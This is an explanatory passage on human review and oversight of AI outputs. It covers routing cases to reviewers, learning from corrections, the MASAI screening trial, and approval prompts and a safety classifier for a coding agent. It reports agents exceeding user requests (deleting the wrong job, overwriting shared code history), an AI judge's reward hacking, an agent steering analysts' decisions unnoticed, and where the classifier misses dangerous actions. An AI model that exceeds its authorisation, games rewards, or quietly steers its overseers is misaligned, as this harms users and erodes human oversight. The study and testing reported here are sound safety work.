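Routing by stakes means using a different C for each case. If an error on a mortgage costs $5,000, a $20 review needs to raise the chance of a correct result by only 0.004 to justify its cost, so the threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.946. If an error on a small overdraft costs $100, the threshold falls to 0.75.

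The threshold never rises above q, however high the stakes, because beyond that point a review adds more errors than it removes. A bank that wants extra protection on its largest loans then needs a better review, perhaps with more time or a second officer.

Cases can go to a person because the AI is unsure or because the stakes are high, and recording the reason is useful. The system in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sends a case to human review if it can't settle on a label or if it is confident that the case needs a specialist. It doesn't distinguish between the two, though doing so would help clinicians understand why they are seeing the case.

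Sending a person the cases on which two models disagree works well only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors were independent, the second model would disagree with 90% of the first model's errors. But Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. With that correlation, the second model would disagree with only 36% of the first model's errors. The correlation between a person's errors and a model's was lower, at 0.41. A person who was also wrong 10% of the time would disagree with about 53% of the model's errors, but would have to judge every case.

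Running two models on every case also takes more compute. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) trains a small probe on past disagreements to flag doubtful answers after running one model once. The method needs no human labels and sends the doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person.

Choosing drafts by confidence, stakes or disagreement leaves some unread, and reviewers need to check a random sample of those to estimate how many are wrong. The warning signal described earlier found 80% of the wrong drafts but left 10 among the 770 that nobody read. Without sampling the unread drafts, the bank could not estimate either figure. Complaints would reveal only the errors that applicants noticed.

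If the officer checks a random sample of 1,000 unread drafts over several weeks and finds 13 errors, the true error rate is probably between 0.7% and 2.2%, provided the officer spots every error. The sample can also turn up kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, and the bank can use it to retrain the routing system. If the bank retrains the system only on drafts it sent to the officer, the system gets no new information about the kinds of drafts it doesn't send.

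### A fixed number of reviewers

The rule (q − p)·C > c assumes that the bank can buy as many reviews as it needs. Suppose the rule selects 230 drafts out of 1,000, but the officer has time for only 100. The bank should then rank the drafts by (q − p)·C, the expected saving from a review, and send the officer the top 100. If the 100th draft has an expected saving of $75, the threshold for p has in effect fallen from 0.91 to 0.80. The officer would not read a draft with p = 0.85, even though a $20 review would have an expected saving of $50.

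The bank can also use the ranking to estimate what extra staff would be worth. Reviewing the highest-ranked unread draft has an expected saving of almost $75 and costs $20, for a net gain of nearly $55. On a quiet day, the officer may have time to read drafts above the original threshold of 0.91, but reviewing those costs more than it is expected to save.

If C and q are the same for every draft, the top 100 are those with the lowest p. The bank can then choose them without calibrated scores, as long as the scores put the drafts in the right order.

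A single ranking can treat groups of customers differently. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which of a small model's answers go to a larger model. The first ranks answers in four languages together, and the second gives each language the same quota. In a joint ranking, a language in which the model tends to express high confidence gets fewer reviews, even if its answers in that language are no better. If the bank's model is overconfident in Spanish, Spanish-speaking applicants will get more incorrect letters that no officer has read.

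Some systems use more than one threshold. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes a system that proposes classifications of security flaws in cars. It confirms the most certain proposals automatically, sends the middle group to an analyst and holds back the least certain. Its operators can change the analysts' workload by moving the thresholds, without retraining the model.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) estimated how many wrong answers a fixed number of reviews could cover when language models answer questions about company accounts. The study tested three small open models on FinQA, a benchmark whose questions require calculations from real filings. Wang compared two scores for ranking the answers. One came from asking the model whether its own answer was true. The other came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity.

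Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the three models, got about 30% of its answers wrong. If people reviewed 20% of the answers, they would see this share of the errors:

| Answers chosen by | All errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20% | 20% |
| The model's own judgement | 37% | 23% |
| The probe | 45% | 40% |

Here "confident" means the model gave the same answer in eight further attempts. These errors made up 19% of all Qwen's answers, and the model's own judgement was barely better than chance at finding them. Even with the probe, about 21% of unreviewed answers would be wrong.

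The probe works only if the organisation has access to the model's internal activity, which is rarely possible with a commercial model. It also performed worse on a second set of financial questions than on the one it was trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did no better at a 20% review budget than a combination of more easily obtained signals from the model's output. Larger models might give different results. No person took part in the experiment, so the percentages show how many errors would reach a reviewer. An officer who caught half of the errors sent for review would find about 22% of Qwen's errors.

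### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested routing in a real screening programme. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support.

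In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The developers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, but only 7.2% of those in the trial received a 10. For examinations with scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves.

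In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists, not the AI, decided which women came back for more tests. The AI labelled about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

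| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (the catch rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. It could hardly have fallen by more than half, because at least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower than with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result meets their standard, but it does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

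The trial tested routing and AI assistance together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Routing explains most of the fall in workload, because it removed the second reading for most women. The scores and marks that radiologists saw probably did more than routing to increase the number of cancers found. Hernström and colleagues also wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. This could make each reading more useful, but it could also lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk.

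The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers that doctors can now treat earlier, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring, but only later screening rounds can show whether women now have fewer advanced cancers.

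The researchers followed up all the women and found cancers among those whose scans had passed the screening, including women with low AI scores. A bank would have to run a random audit to get this kind of information. Cancers that caused no symptoms during the follow-up could still be missing from the count.

Follow-up matters more if no person looks at the low-risk cases. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study, published in March 2026, in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The rate of cancers found rose by 15%, but the share of women recalled for more tests rose by almost as much. Under this arrangement, if the AI wrongly scores a scan as low risk, no radiologist can find the cancer at that screening.

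## Correcting an output, and teaching the model from the correction

Suppose the loan officer opens a draft refusal letter that gives low income as the reason, but the file shows that the real problem is that the applicant started their job only two months ago. The officer can reject the letter, edit it or tell the model what is wrong with it. If an AI agent is handling the whole application, the officer can also take over. If the letter has already gone out, the officer can only try to undo the decision.

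| Form | What the person supplies | What the system does with it | When the effect outlasts the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | A "no", perhaps with a reason | Withholds the output, then tries again or passes the case on | If developers train on the rejection |
| Edit | A corrected version | Uses the person's version | If developers train on the change, or the system shows it to the model in later cases |
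| Criticise in words | A description of the fault | Writes a new version | If the criticism becomes training data or a standing instruction |
| Take over midway | The next actions | Pauses, and may record what the person does | If developers train on the recorded actions |
| Undo | A decision to reverse an action | Restores the earlier state, where that is possible | If someone also records the action as wrong |

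Unless the bank also uses the correction to teach the model, the model stays the same and can give the next applicant the same false reason. The forms of correction also differ in how much a model could learn from them. A rejection shows that the letter was bad but not why. An edit shows a better letter, and the two versions make a preference pair for training a reward model. But if the officer also changed the greeting, the pair doesn't show which change mattered, whereas a sentence of criticism does.

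### DAgger: collecting corrections where the model goes wrong

Much of the theory of learning from corrections comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose the bank's agent processes an application in 50 steps, and the bank trains it on records of how experienced officers did the job. If the agent enters the wrong income at step 5, it reaches a situation the officers rarely or never faced. The records contain few or no examples of how to recover, so the agent may make more mistakes that take it even further from the situations in the records.

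Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance of a mistake at each step while the agent is still on track. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally how mistakes build up. The first one comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the agent gets every step from then on wrong, which is T − t + 1 steps. Adding up these products gives an expected number of wrong steps that is never more than

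**T²ε**

With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 25. The sum is only about 11, because many runs contain no mistake or only a late one. With 100 steps, the sum rises to about 37, so doubling the number of steps more than triples the errors. Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, like the angle of a robot's joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some of these problems, a small early error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

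DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing examples of recovery. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the method, which works like this:

1. Developers train a first model on the expert's records.
2. They run the model and record the situations it reaches, including those its own mistakes create.
3. The expert states the right action for each of these situations.
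4. Developers add these labels to all the data collected so far.
5. They retrain the model on the whole set and go back to step 2.

At the bank, an officer would look at the file with the wrong income and write "check the payslip and correct the figure". The next version of the agent would then have an example of how to recover from that mistake.

With DAgger, the expected number of mistakes grows with Tε instead of T²ε, which gives 0.5 instead of 25 for the same values. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the full limit as uTε plus a constant, where u is the largest number of steps that one mistake can spoil if the expert acts from then on. The 0.5 leaves out the constant and assumes that u is 1. That is realistic for a wrong number that the agent can correct, but not for a confidential file that it has sent to the wrong person. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows,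 u can be as large as T, and DAgger's limit is no better than that of plain imitation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid growth with T², even if it can consult the expert throughout.

The two values of ε also measure errors in different situations. For plain imitation, ε covers the situations that experts reach, while for DAgger it covers those that the model reaches, which may be harder. The comparison between 25 and 0.5 therefore shows how the limits grow, but the bank can't use it to predict how many mistakes DAgger would prevent.

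### Taking over only when needed

An expert using DAgger has to label all 50 steps of every application, and may find it hard to say what to do without being in control. In some later versions, the person watches the model work, takes over when something goes wrong and hands back control afterwards. Developers then train the model on the steps the person controlled. In other versions, the system prompts the person to take over when its uncertainty is high. An officer who takes over for five of the 50 steps provides a tenth as many labels as one using DAgger.

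If the officer decides when to step in, the training data depend on how many mistakes the officer catches. If the system decides, it never asks for help with mistakes it is confident about. The officer also takes over only after noticing a problem, which may be long after it began. Suppose the agent enters the wrong income at step 5 and the officer takes over at step 30. If developers treat the first 29 steps as good work because nobody intervened, they train the agent to repeat the mistake.

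A person can sometimes correct a robot's plan before the robot moves. Sathi and Tiwari (2026) tested this in *ORDER* with a simulated robot arm that had to clear objects from a table in a safe order. They invented the safety rules so that the rules could not have been in any model's training data. A language model writes the plan, and a human operator checks it and can send back a correction in words. The model then rewrites the plan, and the arm moves once the operator approves. Whenever the operator sent a single correction, the first rewritten plan was executable and had the objects in the right order.

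The operator supplied much of the answer, though. In the worked example, a blue disc lay on top of a brown cube, but the plan began with a grey cylinder. The operator's correction gave the complete order and the plan's structure. So the result shows that the model can follow a detailed instruction, which is easier than working out the right order from a hint. The operator also has to spot the mistake. Without corrections, even the variant with the highest number of perfect plans put all the objects in the right order in only 50 of 82 new scenes. The operator's message changes only the current plan, so the model can make the same mistake in the next scene.

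### Editing the model's reasoning

Pointing out a language model's mistake in conversation doesn't always work. Participants in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) were told that the AI assistant was very reluctant to contradict itself, and that one mistake would often shape its later answers. They were advised to reset the conversation several times.

*SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes an interface that combines a correction with a reset. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the user edits the reasoning directly, as in a document with tracked changes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, explain and test the method more fully. Once the user has corrected a step:

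1. Software compares the two versions and divides the text into the parts before, within and after the edit.
2. It trims filler and hides numbers in the first part, highlights the edited part, and removes most of what follows, since that may depend on the mistake.
3. A second language model condenses the result into a short hint.
4. The original model receives the question again, together with the hint.

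The text processing in step 2 matters because a model that sees much of its old text may continue to the same wrong answer. Without this step, the method corrected 23% fewer errors.

The researchers compared editing with ordinary dialogue on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and on STEM20K, their own set of 20,000 harder ones.

| Share of questions answered correctly | First attempt | After one round of dialogue | After one round of editing |
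|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 89.1% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| STEM20K | 54.2% | 65.2% | 74.9% |

On STEM20K, dialogue therefore fixed about 24% of the questions the model had first got wrong, and editing fixed about 45%. After four rounds, the totals were 80.4% for dialogue and 86.7% for editing. *SafeWork-R1* gives the same percentages on ScienceQA, but describes them as covering only questions the model first got wrong, which would make both methods look far more effective. The *Deep Interaction* figures make more sense as running totals, because they start from the first attempt.

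In these large tests, a program called QAgent wrote the corrections instead of people, using a worked solution to each question. To check the program, the researchers had university students correct 200 hard questions that the model had failed. The students had fixed 10 after one round and 172 after four, compared with 0 and 150 for QAgent. Capable students therefore seem to do at least as well as QAgent, but a user who can't find the faulty step would get much less from the method.

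The user can also comment on the reasoning and leave the editing to a model, as in *Co-FactChecker* (2026), a system for checking factual claims. One participant reported that the model misread their feedback and made the wrong edits, and that the reasoning was then hard to correct.

Editing the reasoning leaves the model unchanged. When researchers asked SafeWork-R1 the same questions again, it got over 90% right if the prompt contained the final corrected reasoning, but only about 60% if it contained the full dialogue. The correction lasts only if the system can find the right piece of stored reasoning and put it in the prompt. The laboratory planned to build a database of past errors for this purpose. *Co-CoT* (2025) proposes logging each original step with the user's revision. The system then uses the log to choose among possible answers and to add notes to the prompt, such as "User prefers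 counterexamples over assumptions". A general note like this can carry over to new questions, but also to ones where the preference makes no sense.

### Training on written critiques

Developers who want a correction to change the model itself have to train on it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues used people's written critiques to train AI judges that give reasons before choosing between two answers. The judge's own reward during training is

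- −1 if its output has the wrong format
- 0 if it picks the wrong answer
- 1 if it picks the right answer but its reasons don't match the human critique
- 1 + λ if it picks the right answer and its reasons do match

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the reasons count. Another AI model scores the match. Its score combines the share of the person's main points that the judge found with the share of the judge's points that the person also made. If the score used only the first share, a judge could score well by listing every fault it could think of, and the researchers found that this version tended to lead to reward hacking.

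They tested the method on two small judges. After about 70 training steps, the judges trained with critiques did consistently better on new comparisons than judges trained on verdicts alone. Because critiques are expensive to collect, the team trained another model to predict this reward for comparisons that had only a verdict, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. Judges trained this way did about as well as those trained with human critiques throughout.

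A critique used like this, whether correct or mistaken, can influence every answer the judge later scores, so it has a much wider effect than an officer's comment on one letter.

### Asking for decisions early

A person may be unable to correct a long or technical output because they can't tell what is wrong with it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the user make many small decisions before the model produces anything. In the paper's test, a non-expert wants a website, and the model has to write a detailed list of requirements for it. The system divides the task into a tree of topics. At each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". It then revises the remaining topics based on the answers.

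The researchers scored each finished document by the share of the user's intended requirements that it met. They compared the method with a free conversation and with coding tools that wrote the document without asking the user any questions.

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Free conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
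| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares small decisions with free conversation, which gave Gemini a lower score than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, small decisions improved the score by 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and less than 4% for Claude. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the model and on what the developer would otherwise have done.

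A language model played the user in the 37 test cases behind these figures, and another scored the documents. The simulated user had a full description of the intended website, which covered its preferences on most topics, whereas real customers often don't know what they want until they see it. The researchers also hired one non-expert for ten cases, and the documents matched the intended website more closely as that person made more decisions.

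The user's replies can also improve the system for later users. The team trained the model that asks the questions, penalising it for questions that the simulated user answered with "don't care". The average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, and reached 0.559 when the reward also depended on how well the results matched the intended website. The paper warns that accumulating preferences can amplify an early misunderstanding, because later questions build on earlier answers.

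### What a scientist caught at an X-ray beamline

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, recorded who corrected whom while AI agents ran real experiments. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, one scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents. The specialists ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The team worked for more than 50 hours over three experiments. An AI then audited every message to find who had introduced each error and who had caught it first.

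| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist agents' errors | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Caught first by the scientist | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |
| All agents' errors, including the lead agent's | 77 | 137 | 121 |
| Caught first by the scientist | 15 (19%) | 12 (9%) | 26 (21%) |

These percentages cover only errors that someone noticed, so they are not catch rates. If any errors went unnoticed, the scientist's share of all errors must be lower. But the scientist might also have caught some of the errors that an agent reported first.

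The scientist mostly caught errors that could only be spotted with scientific judgement or by looking at the results, and many were visible in the plots. In one case, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong one of two crystal structures. In another, the analysis had assigned orientations to data with no valid peak. The scientist also noticed that the measured points lay on a grid of 0.05 mm, although the team had set a minimum step of 0.01 mm. The lead agent had already confirmed the setting, but the program was not applying it.

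Agents then found and repaired the causes, since they had the code and the logs. According to the audit, the scientist made only one repair across all three experiments. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved at least two participants.

The scientist could also take over through the ordinary command line, interrupt a motor by hand, or close the program that connected the agents to the instrument. Undoing a step was harder, because a measurement can change a sample irreversibly.

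### Wrong corrections, and errors missing from the log

The audit also counted 21 errors by the scientist, and the agents caught 19 of them. The scientist once gave the wrong data folder and once gave a value off by a factor of ten. When the scientist said that no data had been collected yet, the lead agent looked at the files and disagreed. The count would miss any wrong statement that the agents accepted and nobody noticed.

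An AI system that follows corrections more closely is also more likely to follow wrong ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn that their editing method may lead a model to accept a mistaken correction and then justify it. Their large tests don't measure how often this happens, because QAgent took its corrections from worked solutions. The bank could measure it by deliberately giving its model wrong corrections and counting how often the model points out that they conflict with the applicant's file.

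Training on logged corrections creates another problem, because the log contains only what reviewers noticed. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, the officer repaired 20 wrong drafts and spoiled 19 correct ones. A model trained on this log would learn from nearly as many edits that introduced errors as edits that fixed them. It would also learn from the 25 wrong drafts that the officer overlooked, which the log records as approved.

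The log also depends on which outputs reach the officer. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, studied how to choose outputs for review when the aim is to collect corrections. They prove that the best rule is to send an output to the reviewer if

**η > α + βc**

where η is the probability that the reviewer would change the output and c is the cost of the review. The value of α depends on how many unnecessary reviews the organisation accepts, and β depends on its budget. Unlike the rule for deciding whether a review is worth its cost, this one takes no account of how harmful an error is. It would choose a letter that probably has a clumsy sentence over one that has a small chance of containing an unlawful reason.

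In practice, the system has to learn η from the outputs it has already sent for review. Like any routing system retrained only on reviewed drafts, it therefore learns nothing new about the kinds of output it skips. Mirrokni and colleagues can guarantee a limit on the average share of unnecessary reviews, but not on the errors among skipped outputs, because nobody observes those errors during use. The method also treats the reviewer's decision as correct, so it counts a needless edit as a discovery and an overlooked error as a confirmed answer.

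Before training on the log, the bank could have a second officer check every edit. In the example, this would add at most 44 reviews per 1,000 drafts, not counting style edits, and would remove many of the harmful edits. To find any of the 25 wrong drafts that the first officer approved, the second officer would also have to reread a sample of the approved letters.

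## Approving the decisions and actions of AI agents

An AI agent that stops for approval halfway through a job delays the rest of the job, whereas a loan officer can leave a draft letter unread until there is time for it. Suppose an engineer at the bank asks a coding agent to update the software that produces the refusal letters. The job can take hundreds of steps, as the agent reads files, edits code, tests its changes and possibly installs the new version. Some of these steps trigger an approval prompt, and the agent waits for the engineer to respond.

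### What runs freely and what raises a prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which an AI classifier takes over most of these approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, unless the user had already chosen another setting.

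| Action | With approval prompts | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Editing a file inside the project | The user approves | Runs freely, since the user can review and reverse the edit later |
| Running a command | The user approves, unless the user has written a rule allowing it | The classifier decides, unless a narrow rule allows it |
| Sending code or passwords outside the organisation | The user approves | The classifier is meant to block it every time; the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally |

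The prompt shows the engineer the command that the agent is about to run. This is often a single line, which may not contain enough information for the engineer to judge it. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was a normal way to cancel a job, but it named the wrong one. To notice the mistake, the user would have had to compare that name with the name of their own job.

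An agent can also present a plan before it starts, describing in ordinary language what it intends to change, and the engineer can reject the plan if the approach is wrong. Approving a plan sets the direction of the whole job, rather than settling one action as approving a command does, but it leaves many of the actions open. The engineer can't tell from a plan to "remove old letter templates" whether the agent will delete them from a private copy or from the server that the whole bank uses. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, so they may have approved actions that they never considered.

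### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve out of habit.

The approval rate alone can't show how carefully users check an agent's commands. If only one command in 100 should be refused, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them. The difference in approval rates between commands and plans is also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a safe and workable plan to get a different design. To find out whether people read plans more carefully than commands, researchers would have to put known errors into both and compare how often users catch them.

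Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. For most of them, the rule covered a general-purpose tool such as Python, which can do almost anything, so it removed most of the protection. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Users never see a dangerous command that runs without a prompt, which lowers both the share of errors that reach a person and the catch rate.

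### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

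The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having people check the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate in this experiment only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and about 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

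Human testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous prompt. People who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, in which case the late figure would partly reflect which testers got that far. Either way, fatigue can't account for most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands.

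The testers worked in a disposable environment set up for the study, not on their own code. They had less reason to read a command than a developer whose own files are at risk, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing bad could happen. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their daily work. The experiment also used only clearly dangerous commands, and it gave no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier.

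### The classifier that replaced most prompts

The classifier is a language model. For each action it checks, it receives the user's messages, the agent's actions so far and instructions on what to block. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying data, turning off logs and changing systems that other people use. The classifier treats anything the agent does beyond the user's request as unauthorised.

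Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the classifier makes its decision, so that a persuasive explanation can't lead to an approval. It also removes the results of earlier actions, so if the agent tries to stop a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

The check has two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and blocks the action when uncertain. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

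| | False alarm rate | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose 1,000 of the bank agent's actions reach the classifier and five of them are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 85 harmless actions, enough to make the agent tiresome to use. With both stages, the classifier would block about four harmless actions and about four of the five dangerous ones.

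The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier would accept the request as permission, even though the user never mentioned overwriting the history. Users who review the action themselves have an advantage here because they know what they meant.

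Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on artificial cases designed to make it fail. The miss rate on these cases later fell from 12% to 7%, after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in one mode than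 in the other, the percentages will differ even if the modes are equally safe.

#### When the person gets the decision back

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the program stops.

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would have to check about 5,000 harmless actions before false alarms alone caused 20 blocks. A return to manual approval therefore usually means the agent keeps trying something questionable, although a single false alarm can lead to three blocks if the agent retries nearly the same action. The user, who may have been doing other work for an hour, then has to find out what the agent was trying to do and why.

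Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It compares auto mode favourably with users clicking through routine prompts, but its engineers concede that the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. As with routing by stakes, careful review is worth the time when an error would be serious. The bank's engineer could let the agent edit and test the letter software in auto mode, then personally review the changes before installing them on the system that sends letters to every applicant.

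### Fifty analysts and an agent that took sides

An approval prompt at least marks a point where someone has to decide. An agent can also influence a decision earlier, by recommending how to do the work. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, which Anthropic released in October 2026, reports a randomised trial of this influence.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, each spent about an hour working with Claude Code. They analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to extend its advisory service to all farms or close it. They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options: how to measure productivity, which statistical comparison to make, which farms to include and how much weight to give each farm.

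The analysts did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for that option. It could not falsify data, and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had made no difference. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

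The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, chosen at random. This raised the share of analysts who chose it by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). However, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis, which Herdağdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, suggests that even when an expert makes the final decision, the agent may already have settled most of what it depends on.

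The conversations give some idea of how this happened. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

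Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error, and the trial does not measure how often analysts catch an agent's mistakes. An analyst with no strong view lost little by accepting a sensible suggestion. But a manager may mistake the analyst's signature, or agreement between several analysts who use the same agent, for evidence of independent judgement. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ten teams could reach the same conclusion because they had the same software.

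The trial may overstate the influence of ordinary agents, because its agent had explicit instructions to argue for a side. The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

#### Serious flaws with and without the agent

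According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

Self-selection may account for some of this gap. The coin flips decided only which side the agent took, so people who worked with an agent may have differed in skill or effort from those who did not. Only a large difference between the groups could explain all 49 percentage points, so the agent probably prevented many mistakes. The same agent can therefore reduce errors in the code and also determine choices that the expert is supposed to make. A reviewer who looks only for errors would miss the agent's influence on those choices.

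*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study, gives a less favourable picture of work quality. Researchers watched 20 professionals take a company's data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often divided the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less of the test.

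### The case that agents weaken their overseers

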